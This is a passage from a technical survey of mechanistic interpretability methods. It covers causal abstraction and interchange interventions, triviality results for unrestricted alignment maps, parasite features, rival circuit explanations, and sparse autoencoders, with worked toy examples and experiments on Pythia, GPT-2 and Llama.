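All of these methods start with an algorithm that a person has proposed. Li and colleagues come closest to avoiding this. In a small logic task, they started with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer, then used the pattern of failures to find the missing intermediate steps one at a time. They still needed a defined task and a list of candidate variables, and they describe the method as a structured search over programs, not a general solution. Wu and colleagues accept the same limit for Alpaca. An IIA of 100% would show that an algorithm correctly describes the network, but an untested algorithm might also be correct.

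A low score is harder to interpret, because the network may lack the variable or the search may have missed it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a Boundless DAS search for the carried digit in written-out addition. On new problems, swapping the subspace produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. The search may have been run in the wrong place. Gradient descent can also settle on a poor rotation when a better one exists, so researchers usually run it several times. Wu and colleagues point out that a network could also store a variable in a highly nonlinear form that no rotation can isolate. Researchers might find such a variable with a more flexible map, but Arad and colleagues warn that they might also find variables that the network doesn't have.

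## Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, every network matches every algorithm that solves its task if researchers may use any invertible function as an alignment map.

### The computing rock

Philosophers of mind reached a similar conclusion about physical objects decades earlier. According to an early theory, an object carries out a computation if some mapping pairs its states with the computation's states, so that each change in the object matches a step in the computation. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this theory makes computation trivial. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states. Someone could label the first state "start with 2", the second "add 3" and the third "output 5", and by this theory the rock has added 2 and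 3.

These labels cover only what happened. A calculator would have output 6 if someone had entered 4 instead of 3, but nothing about the rock corresponds to this fact. David Chalmers therefore proposed a stricter theory, which requires the object to have separate parts that match those of the computation and affect one another in the same way.

Causal abstraction requires matching causes, because it compares what the network and the algorithm do under interventions. This seemed enough to rule out counting a rock as an implementation of an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard read the new theorem as a stronger triviality argument, since it applies even to theories that require matching causes.

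### Five premises

The theorem concerns abstraction after translation, tested with interchange interventions, so every value swapped in comes from a run on a real input. It has five premises:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
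3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of that layer's activations makes the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, with causes in earlier layers than their effects and a spare unit in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second premise with probability one, if we ignore rounding, even though many parts of a network, including ReLU, can map different values to the same result. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that training preserves this property in transformers whose neurons use smooth functions. They also compared prompts billions of times in six language models and never found two prompts with the same activations.

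The third premise can fail in theory because a language model with a large vocabulary may be unable to rank some words first. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

### A match built from a table

The running example doesn't satisfy the second premise, because the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 both set all the hidden neurons to 0. This is why a single interchange could rule out the crossed algorithm, which compares the first number with the third and the second with the fourth. No alignment map could have made that algorithm match the network, because any map assigns the same values to identical activations.

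Now suppose we add a neuron h5 = ReLU(x1 + 2·x3) with no outgoing weights, so the network computes its output exactly as before. But each of the 16 possible inputs of zeros and ones now produces its own pattern of activations in the first layer, and this is enough to match the network to the crossed algorithm.

We index the inputs from 1 (0, 0, 0, 0) to 16 (1, 1, 1, 1) and describe the layer with five new coordinates, which all equal the input's index in an ordinary run. We match the crossed algorithm's first check to the first coordinate, which works because the index determines whether the input's first and third numbers are equal. An interchange then replaces the first coordinate with the source's index and leaves the other four at the base's index.

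If the base and source differ, no ordinary run produces the resulting description, so we can choose which activations it represents. We find the crossed algorithm's output and choose any unused activations that make the network produce the same output.

| Base | Source | Description after the swap | Crossed algorithm's answer | Activations we assign (h1 to h5) | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
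| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Alike | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 (the real ones) | Alike |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Not alike | 1.001, 0, 0, 0, 1 | Not alike |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Alike | 1.001, 0, 1, 0, 3 | Alike |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | Alike | 1.002, 0, 1, 0, 3 | Alike |

The second row is the interchange that earlier refuted the crossed algorithm. The full table has 256 rows. 16 are ordinary runs, and we can fill in the other 240. If we never use the same activations twice, the map is invertible and IIA is 100%.

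The proof does the same for networks and algorithms of any size, one layer at a time. It depends most on the second premise, because the map must recover exactly which inputs were the base and source. The first and third premises ensure that the table always has unused activations available. Inputs and interchanges can be put in a list, while activations vary continuously, so each answer has more activations available than any list could contain. The fifth premise covers the rows where the base and source are the same, since the map can't change the answer there.

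Earlier safeguards don't prevent this. Every swapped coordinate comes from a real run, as interchange interventions require. The assigned activations never occur in an ordinary run, but they can be as close as we like to activations that do. For example, the input 1, 0, 0, 0 produces the activations 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, and we changed only the first value, by a thousandth. Requiring patched activations to stay near normal ones would therefore not exclude the table.

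The problem is that the map carries out the crossed algorithm, and the network contributes only the last step, from activations to an answer. With unrestricted maps, DAS can therefore, like a probe, exploit information that the network never uses, as the table does with h5.

### Untrained networks that pass the test

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone would find it by accident. Sutter and colleagues tested whether this happens by running DAS with three kinds of map: one that only selects neurons, one that rotates the layer, and a reversible neural network, which is nonlinear and becomes more flexible as it gets deeper or wider.

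The first experiment used the task from the running example, with a vector of four numbers for each object and a trained network that was over 99% accurate. With rotations, IIA for the pair algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS study. With the nonlinear map, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the result no longer showed where the network compares the pairs. On a network with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for a useless match.

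A second experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", where each letter stands for whether two objects are equal. A different algorithm gives the same answers by computing "q and (p or r)". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first algorithm's intermediate results in its second layer, and another to store the second algorithm's intermediate results there. With rotations, the right algorithm had an IIA of about 100% in each network, while the wrong one had about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With the nonlinear map, the difference almost disappeared in both networks. This is stronger evidence than the result on random weights, because the test fails to distinguish two algorithms in a network that can do the task.

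They also studied Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on indirect object identification, the task with two names. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the same order the second time. The nonlinear map perfectly matched models of every size with random weights to this algorithm. It also matched the trained models with 31 million and 70 million weights, though less accurately, even though those models can't do the task. The theorem's fifth premise is false for these models, but that hardly affects IIA, because nearly every test combines two different inputs, and the map can then produce the right answer even where the model's own answer is wrong.

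Training reduced how flexible the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training, and rotations came close only at the end, roughly tracking the model's accuracy.

None of the three kinds of map worked for one algorithm, which stores the first object in the equality task and computes everything else in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map. They found no two inputs with the same activations among 1.28 million, so the network had not lost the first object's identity. But the activations for inputs with the same two equalities could be extremely close together, which makes them hard to separate. The map reached over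 99% accuracy on its training data when trained on 1,000 interchanges, but no more than 55% when trained on 1.28 million.

Geiger, Harding and Icard take this difficulty as a sign that the maps in the theorem are very complex. That seems right for this algorithm, but the other experiments show that researchers can easily learn a misleading map for some algorithms.

### What a match should predict

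The table in the running example covers only 16 inputs. Sutter and colleagues likewise describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and their theorem doesn't imply that a map learned from some inputs would work on others.

Ordinary tests on new data are not enough to catch this. Except where stated, the IIA scores above all come from interchanges that the maps were not trained on. Testing with entirely new names worked better. In the first Pythia experiment, the training and test sentences were different but shared some names. When Sutter and colleagues removed this overlap, they could no longer find a match for the 410-million-weight model with random weights. For the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored 100%, and the rotation did reasonably well. Wu and colleagues' matches in Alpaca and in a random model showed the same pattern. But the test with new names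 involved only one algorithm. It separated a trained model from an untrained one, and nobody has shown that it can separate a right algorithm from a wrong one in the same trained model.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their definition of implementation, since even a contrived map lets a researcher change one of the algorithm's variables without disturbing the others. They compare the theorem to results showing that any agent that behaves successfully must contain some internal structure corresponding to its task, but not what form that structure takes. In their view, a contrived map lacks explanatory value because explanations should help us predict what a system will do in cases we haven't seen.

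They say prediction matters so much because researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, they often want to know how it will behave after further training, and most tasks have no complete list of inputs. Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the two items in each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, as long as the child can tell them apart. If the child fails, we would conclude that the original explanation was too broad.

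The crossed algorithm fails a test like this. On 3, 1, 2, 2 it predicts "alike", because the first and third numbers differ and so do the second and fourth. The network outputs "not alike", as the pair algorithm predicts. Comparing answers doesn't help when an algorithm gives the right answer on every input. The test then has to be whether the same map still works on new kinds of input. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect it to work only if it picks out quantities that the network uses. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

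This reply makes "the network implements this algorithm" a very weak claim, and the interesting claim then depends on which new cases a researcher cares about. If we cared only about the 16 inputs of zeros and ones, the crossed algorithm would seem to explain the network with h5 as well as the pair algorithm does. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that for one fixed behaviour of one system, it is hard to see what more we could demand. Researchers are almost never in that position, but the example suggests that good prediction is evidence about how a network works, not all we mean by "how a network works".

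### Are variables stored linearly?

The other way to avoid the theorem is to restrict the maps. A rotation of five coordinates has only ten adjustable angles, far too few to place 240 swapped descriptions one by one. The general result therefore doesn't hold for linear maps, although *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that they still allow some false matches.

But linear maps may be too weak, and if we allow non-linear maps, we have no principled way to decide how complex they can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. The choice of linear maps is based on the linear representation hypothesis, usually stated as the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

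*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that a network represents all the features it uses linearly, from a weak one, that it represents some of them linearly. The survey lists linear representations of sentiment, truthfulness, the location of places and many other features. One reason to expect such representations is that networks consist largely of weighted sums, which can easily read and change information stored along a direction.

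The evidence for a linear representation depends on how researchers define the feature. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes predicted whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When researchers trained probes to predict whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The model's representation of the board had seemed nonlinear because the first probes were trained to predict the wrong variable.

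The strong version has clear counterexamples. Language models arrange days of the week and months of the year in circles, and the numbers in addition problems in a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that a strong version is "almost certainly false" for transformers, although many features are still approximately linear.

Some of these counterexamples are less serious for alignment maps, though. A circle needs a plane rather than a line, but DAS can swap a plane just as easily. Feucht and colleagues, for example, had no trouble isolating the starting month with DAS. A better counterexample comes from small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences. These networks use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's size to store the symbol's position in the sequence. Symbols at different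 positions can then lie along the same line, so no rotation can separate them. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that nobody has yet found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model. This gives linear maps some support, but most searches have used linear methods, which would not have found such a variable.

Theory offers less support for linear representations than researchers often assume. Lee and colleagues point out that the main proofs of linear structure apply only to a model's last layer, while most interpretability work concerns the middle ones, and that the weak version of the hypothesis is almost impossible to refute because a failure with one feature never shows that other features aren't linear. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses. A researcher who relies on linearity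 therefore needs evidence for the particular variable, layer and model, and can't infer it from success with other features.

### The same dispute as with probes

Researchers who use probes have long faced the same choice between simple and powerful tools. They have used control tasks, plotted accuracy against complexity, and penalised probes that take a lot of information to describe, but according to Sutter and colleagues, none of this settled how powerful a probe should be allowed to be.

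Too much expressive power is a more serious problem in an alignment map than in a probe. A probe only reads activations, so an overly powerful one overstates how accessible some information is. An alignment map is also used to change them, so if it is too powerful, it can produce the behaviour that is supposed to confirm the algorithm.

Partial remedies exist. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends matching each variable to a separate group of low-level variables, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. It acknowledges that contrived maps could still pass. Researchers can also repeat the search on a network with random weights, using the same kind of map. This check would have shown that the perfect scores on Pythia were uninformative.

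Comparing maps of different complexity may also help. In Pythia, the nonlinear map scored well throughout training, while the rotation's score rose as the model learned the task, so the rotation seems the better indicator of what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. The rotation's score also sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the rotation, too, had learned part of the task.

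## False matches and rival explanations

Allowing only linear maps rules out a lookup table that maps each activation separately, but a linear match can still pass every interchange test and misdescribe how the network computes its answers. Several incompatible matches can also pass equally well, in which case researchers can't use the test to choose between them.

### A direction with a borrowed effect

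Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a single direction can pass the test without describing the computation. Their example is a network with one input x, three neurons and an output y:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, y = 2·h2 + h3.

The output always equals the input, and h3 carries the value from one to the other. h1 also varies with the input but has no effect on the output. h2 would affect the output if it changed, but it is dormant, meaning it stays at 0 on every input. The table shows what happens when we swap values from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

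| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (x = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source (x = 5) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with h3 swapped | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with h1 and h2 swapped | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base swapped along the diagonal between h1 and h2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the plane of h1 and h2, the base is at (1, 0) and the source is at (5, 0). The difference is (4, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (2, 2). Swapping that component moves the base to (3, 2). The network doubles the 2 in h2 and adds the result to the output, which becomes 5.

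The diagonal gets its information from h1 and its effect from h2. It does as well as h3 on an interchange test, although neither h1 nor h2 contributes to the output in an ordinary run.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. To do this, the model has to keep track of whether the correct name came first or second. They used DAS to find a direction for this position in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream just after that layer.

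The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. They removed the part of the MLP direction that lay in those dimensions and patched along the rest. For the residual stream, they removed the part that isn't read by the name movers, the heads that copy the right name. The table shows how far each patch narrowed the gap between the two names' scores. A value above 100% means the model scored the wrong name higher on average.

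| What they patched | Gap narrowed by | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that has no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The residual stream direction has nearly the same effect without the removed part, but the MLP direction loses most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP layer even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. When the layer's weights were replaced with random numbers, there was still a direction with a stronger effect than the original one, so the effect can't depend on anything the layer had learned.

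Dormant pathways may also explain why ROME can edit facts at layers where causal tracing finds no sign of them. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits at layers 20 to 35 by changing activations along one direction. When they removed the part of that direction with no effect of its own, the intervention almost completely stopped working. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

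### Illusion or discovery

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that h3, the neuron that carries the input in the small example, fails the same test. The output depends only on 2·h2 + h3. Removing the part of the h3 direction that can't change this sum leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 loses 80% of its effect.

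By the same calculation the diagonal loses only 60%, so here the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. If we rescale what remains to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, both directions keep their full effect. Either way, the test can't identify h3. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer can give the diagonal the role of h3. They argue that GPT-2 is different, because such a rotation would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream, and the parts of a transformer seem to do different jobs.

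Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They read a flip rate of 4% as a failure to find anything, and note that a patch can halve a tiny gap between two scores without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that a component which consistently closes half of the gap matters, because three such components together would flip the answer. In an experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The experiment could show only that some direction makes the model return the source's answer.

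The two groups agree on most of the facts. Wu and colleagues' search also found the name's position in the residual stream (IIA of about 70%) and almost nothing in the MLP layer (4%). They disagree about how to describe an effect that appears only when a researcher patches part of a layer. In the small network, swapping along the diagonal raises the output by 4, and swapping along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 4. One interpretation is that the plane contains two real variables that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely in GPT-2, because every MLP layer between two communicating components would then probably contain such a pair. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure".

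Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make part of this dispute measurable. They compare patching along each learned direction with patching the whole state at the same place, which needs no training and transfers only what the network computed there. They prove that when the changes are small enough for a linear approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction, as in the small network.

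Patching a learned direction often changes a model's output more than patching the whole state does. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, patching a DAS direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. The usual training objective rewards DAS for making the target answer ever more probable. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole-state patch, most of the excess disappeared. They conclude that the excess comes largely from the objective, but they don't think this settles whether to call it an illusion.

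If patching a direction changes the output but patching the whole state doesn't, the result shows what someone could make the network do. Showing how the network normally computes its answers requires an effect that the network's own states produce.

### Parasite features

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything the model computes at a position has to pass through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and, as a further precaution, chooses subspaces that share as little information as possible instead of those with the largest effect.

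Searching only the residual stream doesn't prevent false matches, however. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe some that need neither dead dimensions nor dormant neurons. They imagine copying a language model that handles English grammar well and adding one neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1). The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can use a direction halfway between this one and the neuron's, and swapping values along it makes the subject's gender control the verb's number. The result, which they call a parasite feature, joins a direction that separates inputs to an unrelated one that steers outputs.

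Their main theorem says that an invertible linear map can do this under three conditions:

1. Some direction separates the inputs. Activations from one class all lie above a value d on it, and those from the other class all lie below −d.
2. Some direction steers the output. The network gives one answer when an activation lies above a threshold t on it, and the other answer below −t.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and gap / spread > (reach + t) / 2d.

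The spread is the largest difference between two activations from the same class, measured along the separating direction. The gap and the reach are measured along the steering direction. The gap is the smallest distance from an activation to the nearer threshold, and the reach is the largest distance from an activation to 0.

The third condition arises because the map multiplies a difference along the separating direction by some factor to produce a shift along the steering direction. The factor must be small enough that a swap within a class never crosses a threshold and large enough that a swap between classes always does. Suppose d is 1, the spread is 0.2, t is 1, and every activation is at a distance of 2 to 3 from 0 along the steering direction. The gap is 1 and the reach is 3, so any factor between 2 and 5 works. With a factor of 3, a swap within a class shifts an activation by at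 most 0.6, which is less than the gap. A swap between classes shifts it by more than 6, enough to take it from 3 to below −1.

The proof also assumes that the network gives the algorithm's answers when nothing is swapped, because swaps within a class leave the answer unchanged. But none of the conditions requires the two directions to be related. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations. A rotation can't multiply the shift, so the classes must be further apart (d must exceed the reach plus t) and each class must be compact along both directions.

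### Gender and verb number in Pythia

To see whether trained models meet such conditions, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than the one in DAS. It rotates the activations, applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and then swaps one of them.

They applied it to the residual stream of Pythia-1b, which handles ordinary agreement well. They invented a rule that sets the verb's number by the subject's gender: "The man next to the counter" should take "is", and "The woman next to the counter" should take "are". The model prefers a singular verb in both cases, so they measured how far each swap changed its preference. The map made the subject's gender control the verb's number on sentences it hadn't been trained on, most strongly at layer 4.

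The same method worked in Qwen2-1.5B. In GPT-2 Medium, an ordinary rotation did as well as the more flexible map, and each changed the odds between the two verb forms by a factor of about 12 at its best layer. DAS, which also uses a rotation, may therefore find parasite features. In Llama-3.1-8B, such features made the topic of a review control the model's judgement of its sentiment. Swapping between food and entertainment multiplied the odds of the target judgement over the other by about 37.

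### The carried one in Llama

A parasite feature is dangerous when it looks like a reasonable hypothesis. The false match with gender is harmless because nobody would propose that gender controls verb number. Sutter and colleagues argue that the dangerous kind of match occurs with the carried 1 in two-digit addition, a variable in the MIB benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of these sums. If it stores a carry variable, replacing that variable's value in 27 + 64 with "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81.

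DAS had reached only 65% on this variable in the benchmark. The more flexible map produced a strong match at layer 20, but three further results suggest that this match does not reveal a variable DAS had missed.

They first mapped the two coordinates by moving a randomly chosen sum's activation to each point in the plane and recording how the answer changed. Real sums with a carry were separated from those without one along one diagonal, but all of them lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. Moving along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10.

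Suppose that sums with a carry lie near (1, −1) and sums without one lie near (−1, 1). Replacing only the first coordinate of a sum with a carry with that of a sum without one gives (−1, −1), where no real sum lies, and the answer falls by 10. Replacing both coordinates gives (−1, 1), and the answer doesn't change. So the plane affects the answer only when the swap creates a combination that real sums don't produce, as with the diagonal in the small network.

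For comparison, they drew the same picture for a genuine feature in Pythia-1b, the subject's number, which controls the verb's number. Singular subjects lay where the model produces singular verbs, and plural subjects where it produces plural ones, so moving a sentence to the other class's region changes the verb. In the parasitic cases, the separating and steering directions are at right angles, which Sutter and colleagues emphasise. The position of the real inputs is better evidence than this angle, because the map can stretch the plane and so change it.

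They then removed the two-dimensional subspace. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% after removing random subspaces of the same size. If the model relied on this subspace to carry the 1, removing it should have caused many wrong answers. The drop is larger than the variation between random subspaces (0.13 points), so the model may still make some use of the subspace. They also acknowledge that later components may compensate for the removal, and that this self-repair could hide a real role.

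The last result doesn't have this weakness. The same kind of map can be trained to make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, and it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for each. No sensible method of addition uses a carry to change the answer by 7, so a high score for 10 is no evidence that the model implements the algorithm.

That doesn't prove the match for 10 is parasitic. Sutter and colleagues define parasite features as joining "causally independent" directions, but they don't formally define independence. They consider either of two conditions sufficient in general: the two concepts are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect the boundary set by the other. Gender and verb number clearly meet the first condition in English, but a carry and the tens digit don't, so the argument has to rest on the experiments inside the model. Llama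 may also store the carry in a nonlinear form that these maps can't isolate.

### Thousands of perfect explanations

More than one explanation might remain even if every parasite feature were removed. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and assumptions rule out all others, except those that differ only in stated ways that don't matter. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria make an explanation identifiable, using networks small enough to check almost every candidate.

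The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. The network is trained to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check, for each input, whether it is the only 1.

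Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways, one starting from circuits and the other from algorithms. For the first, they ran every possible part of the network by itself and kept those that gave the right answer on all the test data. They then listed every way to label each circuit's neurons as logical steps that fit the neurons' activations. For the second, they took two candidate algorithms and tried to match their intermediate steps to every possible group of neurons, keeping only matches with an IIA of 100%.

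The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The second found 159 perfect matches, including some for each of the two algorithms. So more than one algorithm, in more than one location, met the criteria.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. The true circuit counts are higher, because the researchers had to skip the largest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. Stopping training at a lower error or adding noise to the inputs didn't solve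 the problem.

In the running example, comparing the two pairs is also an XOR, because the answer is "not alike" when exactly one pair is unequal. With inputs of zeros and ones, the network gives the same 16 answers if we remove k3, k4 or both, so four rival sets of neurons reproduce its behaviour on these inputs. A researcher who preferred the smallest circuit would drop both neurons. But on 3, 1, 2, 5 that circuit outputs 1 ("not alike"), while the full network outputs "alike". With digits from 0 to 9, only the full set always gives the network's answers.

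Language models may differ from tiny XOR networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied pretrained language models from three families on questions in ordinary language. It tested every subset of the group of neurons that a typical demonstration would present as the explanation. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This search was narrower than Méloux and colleagues' because it covered only one group of neurons, but the results suggest that the problem persists in real models and that its size depends on the input.

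### Demanding one explanation

One response to rival explanations is to make the criteria stricter, for example by requiring simplicity, until only one explanation remains. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't narrow the explanations to one in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

They see more promise in a fuller use of causal abstraction. IIA tests only the neurons a researcher has matched to a variable, while the full theory has to account for all the network's states. A researcher could then leave out a component only after showing that it makes no difference. In the running digit example, this would rule out dropping k3 and k4.

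However, there may be no criterion that can single out one explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that explanations of networks are underdetermined in the same way.

### Accepting a class of explanations

Another response is to ask which differences matter. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. The location matters to a researcher who wants to remove a behaviour, but it may not matter to one who only wants to know what procedure the network follows.

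*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports this view with experiments on Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Controlled changes to the inputs led circuit discovery to return circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable in function. The paper concludes that the method samples from a class of equivalent circuits. A difference between two discovered circuits is therefore weak evidence that the model uses different mechanisms.

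Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, extend the idea to separate networks. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets them ask whether two networks work the same way without first saying what that way is. Their method has three steps:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact.
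2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's.
3. Check whether each network is more similar to its own variants than to the other network. If it always is, the score is 0. If it is only half of the time, the score is 1.

They tested this on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All of the networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers hardly distinguished them. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01.

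Earlier studies of the two-name task had found that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit and that Pythia models share a different one. Sun and Toneva's scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. If this holds up, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply the results to Pythia-2.8B.

The method only partly avoids the identifiability problem, because it needs a circuit to determine which components can be changed safely. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took those circuits from earlier work. If several circuits fit equally well, a component outside one may belong to another. A description of the shared algorithm can also be wrong even when the score is high.

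### Judging by prediction

Researchers can also stop requiring an explanation to be unique and ask instead whether it lets them predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues call this position pragmatic and point out that Wu and colleagues partly relied on it to defend DAS. Geiger, Harding and Icard replied similarly to the theorem about unrestricted maps.

Testing predictions can distinguish rival explanations that agree on the original data, as the digits distinguished the four circuits. But testing only whether the parasite features could control the model would not have exposed them, because they worked even on sentences and sums that the maps had not been trained on. The researchers exposed them by testing what must be true of a genuine carry variable: that sums with and without a carry lie where the model gives different answers, that removing the variable spoils the addition,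 and that the same method can't make the carry add 7.

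## Where the variables come from

Researchers proposed the carried 1, the subject's gender and the equality of a pair as variables before they tested anything. Causal methods need such variables to start from, but a network's wiring supplies only neurons. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) stresses that causal claims are relative to a model, so researchers have to justify the model they choose, including its variables. To study honesty in a language model, for example, they have to decide what counts as honesty and which pattern of activations might represent it.

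The second decision is hard because the same activations have infinitely many exact descriptions. We can describe the earlier two-unit layer by m1 and m2 (the sum and difference of the two pairs' gaps), by the gaps themselves, or by m1 and m1 + 5·m2. If we rewrite the neighbouring weights to match, the network gives the same outputs under every description, so we can't tell from the outputs which description contains the real variables.

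### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers let a sparse autoencoder (SAE) choose the description. An SAE converts an activation x into a long list z of feature values, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x by adding up one direction per feature. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|,

where the columns of D are the directions. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. Another version, TopK, keeps only the k largest values. The motivation is the superposition hypothesis, that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, with only a few active at a time.

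A low reconstruction error doesn't uniquely determine the features. In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues point out that we can apply any invertible function to the features z without changing the error, as long as the decoder undoes it. If one solution has separate features for speech and music, another with the same error blends them.

Sparsity rules out many of these blends, but its preference depends on the inputs. If the two gaps are 3 and 1, we can write them as

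(3, 1) = 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = 2·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1).

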